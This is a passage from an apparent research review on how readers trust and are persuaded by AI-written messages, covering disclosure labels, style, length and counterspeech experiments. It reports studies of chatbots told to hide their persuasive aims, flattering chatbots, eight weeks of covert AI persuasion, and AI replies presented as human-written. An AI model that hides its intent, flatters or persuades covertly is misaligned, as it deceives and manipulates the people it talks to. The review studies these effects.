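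This calculation leaves out suspicion, which can reduce trust in Robin even without proof. The penalty may also change as AI becomes more common. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

Disclosing AI use does not always lower trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. A one-line disclosure left trust and willingness to subscribe about the same as no disclosure. A detailed disclosure lowered both, even though it included a statement that a human journalist had checked the article.

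Readers checked an article's sources more often after seeing the one-line disclosure, so they hadn't ignored it. The study had 40 participants and could have missed a small drop in trust. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed disclosure, so people may ask for information that makes them trust a writer less.

*Man vs. machine*, an experiment in several countries, found that people said they were slightly more likely to share, re-read or follow up on AI-generated blogs about research when the label truthfully named AI as the author than when it named a human. These answers measure interest rather than trust, and the AI-generated blogs did worse than human-written ones under either label.

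*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) is the most surprising exception. In the study, 69 people with machine-learning expertise rated abstracts of research papers. Researchers wrote some of the abstracts, a small Llama model wrote others, and the rest were human-written abstracts that the model had edited. About half of the participants knew which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess. The table gives average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

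| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.379 | 0.776 | +0.397 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.283 | 0.831 | +0.548 |
| AI-written | 0.514 | 0.544 | +0.030 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust in all three kinds of abstract. For the AI-written abstracts, however, the increase was tiny, from 0.514 to 0.544. The conclusion seems to rest on only the second score being significantly above zero, which doesn't show that the two scores differed. The gains were larger for abstracts that a person had at least partly written. Among readers who knew the source, the AI-written abstracts had the lowest score, which fits the disclosure penalty, but the sample is too small to put much weight on the gap.

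The difference from earlier research may be partly due to who the readers were. All of them had used language models, and disclosing AI use is increasingly a professional norm in their field, so they may have taken disclosure as a sign of integrity. The largest group, 39%, liked AI but strongly supported disclosing its use. The residents of an apartment building, for example, would probably include fewer people with strong views on disclosure.

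The comparison group may matter more, because Akpinar and colleagues asked its members to judge how likely it was that AI had been involved. These readers searched for odd phrasing and suspicious words, while those who knew the source paid more attention to evidence and results. Disclosure therefore removed a doubt that the task had encouraged. In an ordinary conversation, someone who reads an unlabelled message usually has no reason to think about AI, so a disclosure introduces the idea and could look worse than it did in the study.

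### Trust when nobody mentions AI

The strongest evidence that AI can increase trust in a writer comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, first posted in April 2026). People in the UK wrote paragraphs of at least 100 words about political issues. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version of each paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version, but most accepted it unchanged.

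In June 2026, the researchers measured readers' trust in writers by how much money they sent them. Each of 802 readers saw four paragraphs and received 20 pence for each one. They could keep the money or send some of it to the writer, who would supposedly receive three times that amount and decide how much to return. For example, a reader who sent 12 pence would keep 8 and hope that the writer shared the resulting 36. In reality, the researchers always returned one and a half times what the reader had sent.

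On average, readers sent 1.56 pence more to writers whose paragraphs came from AI, about 8% of the money available. The difference is modest, but it is in the opposite direction to the disclosure penalty.

The AI-assisted paragraphs were also more persuasive. The researchers asked another 7,996 readers for their opinion on an issue before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than the human-written ones did.

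An earlier part of the study may explain both results. More than 10,000 readers had rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, they rated AI-assisted paragraphs higher than the same writers' unassisted ones, by 23.4 points for being informative, 9.5 for clarity, 7.8 for the writer's confidence and 4.5 for friendliness. With AI assistance, the writers also seemed more educated and richer.

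Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions because they gave readers a different impression of the writer than the writer's own words would have. For the trust and persuasion experiments, they chose the 200 paragraph pairs whose ratings AI had changed least and the 200 whose ratings it had changed most.

| How much AI changed readers' impressions | Extra money sent to AI-assisted writers | Extra persuasion from AI-assisted paragraphs |
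|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.58 pence | No significant difference |
| A lot | 2.49 pence | 2.87 points |

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come specifically from distortion, but a simpler explanation is that AI helps most when the original is poor. The main study found larger changes for people whose own writing had made a weaker impression. AI made writers appear 18.3 points more confident if their own paragraphs had seemed unusually unconfident, but only 2.6 points more confident if they had already seemed very confident. The bottom row of the table could therefore include many weak human paragraphs that were easy to improve. The experiment didn't assign distortion at random, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

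These results are compatible with the disclosure penalty because the readers in the two kinds of experiment knew different things. Schilke and Reimann's participants learned that the person had used AI. Röttger and colleagues told readers in the trust game that another study participant had written each paragraph, whatever its actual source. Hohenstein and colleagues likewise found that smart replies improved relationships when people couldn't see that their partner was using them.

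Neither result means that Dana should trust Robin more for pasting AI text. Formal, orderly prose suits a paragraph of at least 100 words explaining a political opinion to a stranger much better than it suits a group chat. Robin's message was also about a laptop Dana would have to pay for, and it left out the most useful fact. If AI had clarified a muddled message from Robin, Dana might well have trusted it more.

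Readers in the trust game weren't asked who or what they thought had written the paragraphs, so their beliefs are unknown. If many had suspected AI and disliked it, the AI-assisted writers should have received less money, unless their better writing made up for the suspicion. The simplest explanation is that most readers never thought about AI.

Few studies show how often people suspect AI unprompted, since asking about it makes them think of it. The groups without AI tools in Møller and colleagues' experiment come fairly close to showing this. Their members had answered questions about AI on social media before they started, and the instructions had forbidden outside AI tools. Even after these reminders and a direct question at the end, they suspected only 13.8% of the other participants. They probably suspected even fewer during the discussion itself.

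That was in January 2025, and people may have become more suspicious as AI text has spread. Readers with technical knowledge can also be much warier when someone asks them to look for AI text. The machine-learning experts who had to guess thought AI had written or edited 53 of 98 abstracts, including ten it had written entirely. It had actually written 33 and edited another 33.

A better test would show people an ordinary thread, ask what they thought of each person in it, and count how many mentioned AI unprompted. Until researchers do this in several settings, it is safer to assume that some readers penalize suspected AI use than that every AI-written reply is automatically penalized.

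### Doubts about replies that people wrote

If Dana starts to wonder whether AI wrote every long message in her building's chat, she can also lose trust in neighbors who have never used a chatbot. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) call this authorship spillover in *PEERPEN*. They built a tool that drafts and revises replies for online mental health communities, and interviewed 15 people who had tried it on a Reddit-like page.

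Several interviewees found the tool helpful but worried about what would happen if everybody had it. One expected people to ask, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" Another imagined how somebody in a crisis would react to an AI reply: "you can't even be bothered to sit down and write out a comment". In such a community, part of a reply's value is the evidence that a stranger cared enough to write it, and even a kind message loses that value if the reader doubts that a person wrote it.

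Participants made these predictions just after a session with an AI writing tool, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether trust in human-written replies fell. The concern may also be weaker in Dana's chat, because Dana mainly wants to know whether to replace a battery, and Luis's $40 repair is useful information even if Luis was barely paying attention.

Møller and colleagues also report that AI use in a thread lowered the quality of later conversation, even among people who weren't using the tools. But their main comparisons are between groups with and without a tool, and lower ratings in a group with AI could come entirely from its AI-assisted comments. These comparisons therefore can't show that readers had begun to judge unaided comments more harshly.

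The abstracts give more direct evidence that human writing attracts suspicion. The experts who had to guess thought AI was involved in 18 of the 32 human-written abstracts, compared with 13 of the 33 written entirely by AI. Trust rose from 0.379 to 0.776 when readers knew that an abstract was human-written, which could be a rough measure of how much trust human authors lose when readers are unsure who wrote the text. But some of the increase may come from a preference for the "human" label, and the study didn't include readers who had no reason to think about AI.

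A simple calculation shows how the cost could spread. Suppose Dana would give 8 out of 10 for trust to a reply from a neighbour's own experience, and 4 to one pasted from a chatbot. If Dana believes that 30% of the replies are pasted but can't tell which, a sensible rating for any reply is:

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

Each neighbour who wrote a reply by hand loses 1.2 points, and each who pasted one gains 2.8. If Dana thinks half of the replies are pasted, everyone's rating falls to 6. The rating can fall even if nobody has started using AI, because it depends only on what Dana believes.

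In practice, the loss of trust wouldn't be equal. Luis's lower-case message about a $40 repair would probably still seem human to Dana. A neighbour who has always written in full sentences and signed off politely would be harder to tell from a chatbot, and would lose more trust even though their writing hadn't changed.

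## Whether sounding like an AI makes a message less persuasive

Dana might ignore Robin's advice because it is labeled as AI-written, because Dana suspects a chatbot wrote it even without a label, or because Dana dislikes the padding and politeness regardless of who wrote them. Researchers need different experiments to separate these causes. Experiments on style, for example, have to keep the argument the same and change only the wording.

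In most of the experiments below, a "point" is one point on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100.

### What a label does

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. With the AI label, support rose by 1.04 points less than with the human label and 0.11 points more than with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant.

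Participants noticed the labels, and most believed them (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one). The AI label may still carry a small penalty, because the margin of error includes a loss of up to 2.89 points relative to the human label. When Gallegos and colleagues left out the 86 people who didn't believe their label, the estimated loss grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded 3.13 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

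The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which may have kept the AI label from making them less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a factual argument is credible whoever presents it, and they expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more personal. For example, Luis's "did mine for 40 bucks" is useful only if Luis really had a laptop repaired, so an AI label would make it worthless, whereas Robin's general remarks about batteries would be just as true with a label.

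*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a newer experiment that tested AI labels in conversation. It ran in the last week of July 2026, just before an EU rule began to require that chatbot users know they are talking to an AI. A GPT-5.6 chatbot argued for one of 60 policies with each of 1,500 UK adults. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points as practically no difference, and the result fell well within that range.

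However, 98–99% of the people in every group, including those who saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. The experiment shows that a redundant label does little harm, but it did not test what happens when somebody learns that a neighbour's message came from a chatbot.

Another group saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which told it what position to argue for and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative, though not significantly more infuriating. The disclosure revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which of the three mattered.

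Other warnings have had mixed results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain AI label didn't change what 2,610 people thought of a chatbot that flattered its users. Labels that warned of the flattery lowered trust slightly but didn't reduce the chatbot's influence. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, telling people that a chatbot is politically biased makes it less persuasive. A reply may therefore lose more persuasiveness when readers suspect it comes from a biased bot than when they suspect a person used AI to save effort.

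The clearest evidence that an AI label alone can reduce persuasion comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), in which people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Both debate groups talked to a chatbot with the same instructions, but one group thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points among people who thought they were talking to a human and by 7 among those who knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers had expected the AI label to increase persuasion because people would find a machine more neutral and less threatening, but participants found the AI-labelled partner less neutral and more threatening.

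Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that their partner was human, but applied no equivalent test to the AI-label group. The published statistics imply that 182 people remained under the human label. If the 87 had moved by 7 points, like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the gap between the labels would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4. If they hadn't moved at all, it would shrink to less than 2. The label probably did have an effect, but the 5.9-point gap leaves out people in the human-label group who weren't deceived.

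An earlier experiment with a similar design found no such gap. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". The label made no significant difference to how much GPT-4o reduced their belief in a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim. However, "expert" doesn't necessarily mean a person. Among participants given that label, 45% later wrote as if their partner had been human and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

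| Experiment | AI label compared with | Difference in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages | A human expert | −1.0 points, not significant |
| Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages | No label | +0.1 points, not significant |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, policy conversations | No label | +0.1 points after adjustment, practically none |
| Boissin and colleagues, conspiracy theories and other doubtful claims | An "expert" | Not significant |
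| Ballot and colleagues, COVID-19 conspiracy theories | A student, journalist or trainee social worker | −5.9 points |

Ballot and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. People may care more about the source when their own health is involved, and they may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. The second explanation fits poorly with the July 2026 policy conversations, where the label made no difference. However, those participants already knew what they were talking to.

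*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), cites another contrary result from Teigen and colleagues, who found that an AI label made political arguments less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper in which corrections of false claims persuaded people more when attributed to a human expert, but also a meta-analysis that found no consistent advantage for human sources. In most of these experiments, an AI label seems to make a factual argument little or no less persuasive, though the effect may be larger on some subjects.

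### What readers' own suspicions do

Dana usually sees no label identifying a reply as AI-written. The closest evidence comes from experiments on advice in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026). In the fourth experiment, people answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them in writing with an advisor, without being told whether it was GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers assigned each advisor an answer to defend, whether or not it was correct. After each conversation, participants could change their answer and then learned the right one.

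When people initially disagreed with their advisor, GPT-5 won them over more often than human advisors did. At the end, 94% of the people who had talked to GPT-5 correctly said that their advisor was an AI. It had still persuaded 69% of them in the final conversation, so recognising an AI doesn't make people immune to its arguments.

Eight of the nine people who took GPT-5 for a person changed their answer. That rate, 89%, was 20 percentage points higher than among people who recognized it as an AI, but the difference is far from statistically significant. If one more of the nine had kept their answer, the rate would have been 78%.

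The comparison is more balanced for the human advisors, because 53% of the people they advised thought they were talking to an AI. The two groups, split by whom people thought they had talked to, had persuasion rates of 51% and 47%. This is some evidence that suspecting an AI does not greatly reduce persuasion. But with only 123 people, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points either way, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

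Neither comparison isolates the effect of belief, since the participants formed their beliefs themselves. Jones and colleagues asked participants about the advisor only after all five conversations, when they had already seen how often it was right. A knowledgeable advisor might therefore have seemed both convincing and machine-like. The same problem affects older research on charity chatbots. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this research, bots that people perceived as human attracted more donations, but those bots may simply have been better at conversation.

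The third advice experiment shows how much an AI's persuasiveness depends on what it says. The 420 students knew that their advice came from an AI. Some could discuss the question with it, while others saw only a one-line message that gave an answer without a reason. In the final round, the AI always supported a wrong answer when the student had been sure of the right one. It persuaded students 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time with the one-line message. The source was an AI in both cases, so distrust of AI can't explain the difference.

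Persuasive advice also needn't be good advice. Among students who never learned the right answers, a model that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations persuaded 48% in the last one, compared with 38% for a model that had always been right. The difference wasn't significant, but these students had clearly not learned to ignore the model that had been wrong.

### What the style does

If people already know they are talking to an AI, a change of style can't affect them by revealing that fact. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested friendliness and tailoring in this situation. They asked 407 people in the UK to consider a fictional city's plan for flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside a large sum for risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating.

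Every version of the assistant used the same counterarguments. The warm version greeted people, praised their questions with phrases like "Great question", and added emojis. The tailored version said it would explain things in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies, then used analogies from that field. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points, but an assistant that combined them did about as well as the plain one. The researchers suggest that personal references seemed odd in a neutral voice but suited a friendly one, though they didn't test this.

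The experiment tested greetings, praise and emojis together, so the result doesn't show that stock politeness like the "Great question!" that opens Robin's message backfires on its own. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and both warmth and tailoring made the text easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues accounted for length and readability, their separate effects were no longer significant. Even the plain assistant answered in bullet points and ended by encouraging people to reconsider, so the study compared kinds of chatbot writing with each other rather than with a neighbour's writing.

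The assistant's style changed people's confidence in the experts by a few points, but apparently not enough to affect their decisions. Among those who had approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference between the versions.

Jones and colleagues found the opposite pattern for flattery. Advisors who opened with flattery were more likely to persuade people, even after the researchers accounted for how those people had opened the discussion. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and advisors may find it easier to compliment people who already seem receptive. The flood-barrier experiment did assign praise at random, so it is better evidence about cause and effect, although it combined the praise with emojis.

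The personality a chatbot expresses also seems to affect people's opinions of it more than their behaviour. Genç and colleagues had 360 people each talk to one of eight charity chatbots, which were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The overall personality didn't affect donation decisions. People found the pessimistic bots less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to give more after talking to them. A researcher who collected only ratings might have concluded that pessimism was bad for fundraising.

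None of these experiments changes only a message's formality or only its stock phrases, as a test of the popular account of Robin's message would need to. Boissin and colleagues came closest, by also varying whether GPT-4o used a neutral or a human-like conversational tone. The tone made no significant difference, whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to an expert. However, the model wrote each reply afresh, so its arguments may have varied along with its tone.

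Genç and colleagues cite research by Pfeiffer and others in which more formal appeals for donations tended to raise more money. This is a correlation, and people expect a charity to write formally. But it does show that formal language isn't unpersuasive everywhere, which fits the idea that the problem is a mismatch between the language and the setting. Researchers could test this idea by rewriting Robin's message in the style of a group chat, keeping the advice the same, and showing each version both in a chat and on a support page.

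### Length and speed

Robin's message is also more than seven times as long as Luis's. Length can reveal that an AI wrote a message, but it also leaves room for more arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), which first appeared in June 2026, shows how strong the effect of more arguments can be. The study compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies to argue about, had paid time for research and could win up to £1,000. Members of the public then discussed one of the policies in writing with a debater or an AI.

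The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Then 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The researchers also ran a version of the AI that had to write messages of human length at human speed. The last column of the table compares each group with the AI in the same round of the study. This comparison puts the original gap at 6.0 points.

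| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points). The researchers tried one other way to close the gap in persuasiveness, but it did not work.

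People also rated the restricted AI as 7.5 points more human-like, but its persuasiveness fell by about 4 points. It should have risen if seeming like a machine were what mattered most. A 294-word reply that arrives in less than a second is an obvious sign of AI, but it also contains far more material, so long replies may make an AI both easier to recognize and more persuasive.

Seeming human could still make a message more persuasive. The restriction changed length, speed and content together, so a larger loss of information could have hidden a small gain from seeming human. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was an AI or ask whether they thought it was, because many took part more than once and the question might have affected later conversations. The ratings of human-likeness therefore measure how human the partner seemed, not whether people believed it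 was human.

The researchers think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it can make. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims were generally more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less strongly, so part of the advantage may come from appearing to have strong evidence.

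The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them in persuasiveness. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used them better.

The setting also helped the long replies. The researchers paid people to take part in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, so they had a reason to read 294 words. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a negligible 0.4.

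The AI-assisted paragraphs that Röttger and colleagues tested fit the same pattern. They were more persuasive than unaided paragraphs, and readers rated them as much more informative.

### Why people said they had or hadn't changed their minds

People who believe conspiracy theories are hard to persuade because they have often heard objections before. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 2,193 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Most then discussed it with an AI that tried to change their minds, knowing throughout that it was an AI. The researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which ones mattered.

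| Version of the conversation, first experiment | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 points |
| People know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the AI's persuasive effect. Without them, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. When instructed to inform or to be brief, it kept most of the evidence and dropped much of the rapport-building, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. Friendly padding such as "I hope this helps" may therefore add very little.

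The results for shorter replies may not contradict the debating study, because those replies were still fairly long. They averaged about 196 words, down from about 409, which is more than three times the length of the restricted AI's messages. They also kept two-thirds of the factual claims. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so length could still have a moderate effect.

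The same limit applies to the warning that the AI would try to persuade. It had no clear effect here, but a warning in the policy conversations halved persuasion. That warning also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose, which is a better reason for suspicion than an openly declared aim.

A second experiment tested something closer to a forum reply, a single message that answered the person's own reasons. It reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about something else. An AI can therefore persuade somebody without a long exchange, provided that its message addresses what the person thinks. Robin's "the right choice depends on several factors" doesn't do this, because it could answer almost any question about a laptop.

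In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to explain their reactions. People whose belief had weakened overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic specific to their claims. Far fewer said the AI was trustworthy or an expert. People whose belief hadn't weakened complained of too little depth or evidence, and some thought the AI was biased or untrustworthy. The list of possible complaints also included repetition and obsequiousness, which resemble common complaints about chatbot style, but the researchers don't report either as a main reason.

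Reactions were often mixed. About 15% of those who had moved towards disbelief also made a criticism, and 11% of those who hadn't moved praised something. Criticism was more common among people whose belief had fallen by 20 points or less (22%) than among those whose belief had fallen further (6%).

People don't always know why they changed their minds. The survey's wording may also have shaped the answers, since it asked people who had changed their minds what they found persuasive and the others why they weren't persuaded. And people may prefer to say "it had good evidence" rather than "it wore me down" because it is more flattering. But their explanations are consistent with the experiment, in which removing the evidence accounted for most of the loss in persuasiveness.

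Distrust of AI played a smaller part. In three experiments with 2,594 people in total, the conversations worked better on those who had said beforehand that they trusted AI. Each step up a seven-point trust scale added about 2 points to the effect. Even people with fairly low trust moved 10.7 points more than a comparison group did.

### Putting the two effects together

A chatbot can make a message more persuasive by improving what it says and less persuasive by making readers suspect an AI. A simple formula adds these effects:

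total effect = content effect + (change in AI attribution × effect of attribution)

Suppose Robin writes a short argument for repairing old laptops, and a chatbot expands it with good evidence. The content effect is how much more the expanded version would persuade readers if their beliefs about the author stayed the same. The change in AI attribution is the increase in the share of readers who think an AI wrote it. The effect of attribution is how much that belief changes how persuasive readers find it.

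In an invented example, the new evidence adds 6 points. The share of readers who suspect an AI rises from 20% to 70%, a change of 0.5, and suspicion costs 4 points:

6 + (0.5 × −4) = 4 points

The chatbot's version is still more persuasive, even though it made half of the readers suspicious. Suspicion would have to reduce its persuasiveness by 12 points to cancel out the effect of its better evidence.

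The label experiments allow a rough estimate of how much persuasion is lost when a reader believes an AI wrote the message. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, switching from the human label to the AI label raised the share of people who believed the author was an AI by at least 84 percentage points and lowered persuasion by 1.04 points. Dividing the drop in persuasion by the rise in belief gives a loss of about 1.2 points, which would make the total in the example 5.4. If the loss were the 5.9 points that Ballot and colleagues found, the total would be about 3.

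The content effect can also be negative. It covers everything about the message except the reader's belief about its author, including tedious phrasing and missing information. The participants in the flood-barrier study always knew they were talking to an AI, so the loss from unwanted warmth was entirely a content effect. The missing price in Robin's laptop advice also falls under the content effect.

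The formula assumes that suspicion reduces persuasiveness equally for every message, but a personal story can lose more than a list of facts. It also treats readers as either believing or not believing that an AI wrote the message, although about 30% of the people who saw no label in the study by Gallegos and colleagues weren't sure who had written it. Finally, it uses the average loss across readers, which will be too low if those who notice the chatbot's style are mainly those who dislike AI.

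An unconvincing message can itself make readers suspect that an AI wrote it. To estimate how much this suspicion reduces persuasiveness, researchers therefore have to manipulate it directly, as the label experiments do. But a label is a poor substitute for a suspicion that a reader forms partway through a reply.

Finally, the formula holds only if people read to the end. Paid participants generally do, but someone who comes across an unrequested reply from a stranger may stop at "Great question!" and never see the evidence further down.

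## AI replies in real social media threads

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), participants consented to take part, passed attention checks and debated a chatbot for at least five rounds of messages. People in a public thread haven't agreed to any of this. A stranger's reply there is usually short, and the recipient can scroll past it. Anyone who changes their mind has to back down in public, and some people are hostile from the start.

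An experiment in a real thread therefore measures the average effect on everyone who received a reply, including those who never read it. If unread replies have no effect, then:

average effect = share who read the reply × effect on those readers

If a reply moves its readers by 10 points but only one person in five reads it, its average effect is 2 points. This average also leaves out onlookers, whom a reply may convince even if the original poster ignores it.

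*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests how much smaller an effect can be outside a survey. For eight weeks, a chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved other users' views by 0.36. On a hypothetical 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, those effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The need to avoid suspicion may have meant that the secret chatbot rarely argued its case. These conversations were also private, so the gap could be different in a public thread.

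### Replies to hateful posts on X

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports an experiment on X users who had posted hate speech. In June and July 2024, the researchers searched X for slurs and other keywords, checked by hand which posts were hateful, and randomly divided the users who wrote them into five groups. One group received no reply. Everyone else received a single public reply, either a fixed message written by people or a message that Llama 3 70B had written for that particular post. Each kind of message had an empathetic version, which pointed to the feelings of the people under attack, and a warning version, which described how hateful posts could damage the user's reputation.

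The researchers sent the replies from accounts with unisex English names. They had set up the accounts at least three months earlier and made them look natural by posting about sunsets and sharing posts from NASA. Every reply was therefore presented as coming from a person, even when an AI had written it.

The researchers followed the authors for two weeks. They excluded 99 accounts that had changed their privacy settings or been suspended, and 15 people who opted out, which left 2,664.

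| Reply | Authors who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed, empathetic | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI, empathetic | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| AI, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The last column compares the average toxicity of each author's posts before and after the reply, as scored by a Google program. To estimate the effect of each reply, Bär and colleagues used a regression:

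outcome = α + θt + βx + ε

Here t is 1 for authors who received the reply and 0 for those in the comparison group, and x stands for characteristics such as an account's age, its followers and its earlier hateful posts. The effect of the reply is θ, α is a constant, and ε is the unexplained variation.

The fixed warnings worked best. Authors who received one posted 1.03 fewer hateful messages (about 11%) than authors who received no reply. The AI's warnings had no detectable effect compared with no reply, and authors who received them posted 0.84 more hateful messages than those who received fixed warnings. The AI's empathetic replies raised toxicity by 2.80 percentage points more than the fixed empathetic replies did, after adjustment.

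Whether the AI replies backfired depends on what they are compared with. The only statistically significant harm relative to no reply was that people who received an empathetic AI reply were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post. But the fixed empathetic messages had almost the same effect (2.62 points, just short of significance), so the problem may have been the appeal to empathy rather than the AI. Few people deleted their posts in either case, about 20 after an empathetic AI reply and 38 after no reply if the five groups were equal in size.

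Some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The study compares four kinds of reply with silence, and two kinds of AI reply with their fixed equivalents, on three outcomes each, which makes 18 tests. Even if no reply had any effect, about one of the 18 would probably be significant at the usual 5% level. Four were, with p-values between 0.022 and 0.048, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. It is therefore no more certain that the fixed warnings worked than that the AI ones failed.

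The results also varied between users. After an empathetic AI reply, people who paid for X Premium posted significantly more hateful messages than non-subscribers. When the researchers accounted for such differences, the AI warnings no longer did significantly worse than the fixed ones.

### Why the tailored replies might have failed

Bär and colleagues suggest that some people recognised the tailored replies as AI-written and resisted them or felt deceived. They cite studies in which people recognised tailored AI messages more easily than generic ones, and others in which people reacted badly to empathy from a machine. But they didn't ask anyone on X who or what they thought had written the replies, so the experiment can't show whether recognition mattered.

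The wording of the messages gives some reason for doubt. One AI reply ended by urging people to focus on "building bridges, not stereotypes", while a fixed message asked them to "build connections, not divisions". A reader looking for chatbot phrases might have suspected either one. In the earlier comparison of counterspeech, research assistants also sometimes mistook crowd workers' stock phrases for AI writing.

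Tailoring alone could also explain the results, because every AI reply was tailored and every fixed, human-written reply was generic. A reply that repeats someone's own words and explains what is wrong with them may feel like a personal rebuke, whoever wrote it, while a generic warning is easier to take as advice. *Echoes of Discord* (2025), a study of how hateful Reddit users respond to counterspeech, notes that they may see it as coercive and become more attached to their beliefs.

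The two kinds of warning also differed in content. The fixed ones focused on what the author could lose, such as job prospects and relationships. The AI's warnings typically began by explaining the harm to other people and then added a clause about the author's reputation. In a separate survey of 500 people, Bär and colleagues found that the AI's messages were as likely as human-written ones to come across as warnings, but people can recognise a message as a warning without being frightened by it.

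Earlier field experiments had found that counterspeech reduced hate. Bär and colleagues think X may have become more hostile since then and that abusive users may now face fewer repercussions. This might explain why most replies had so little effect, but not why fixed warnings worked better than tailored ones on the same platform in the same weeks.

The experiment lacked a group that received tailored replies written by people. If those replies had also failed, tailoring would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also send the same text from accounts that appear human and accounts labeled as bots to test how much the apparent source matters.

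### How people rate AI counterspeech

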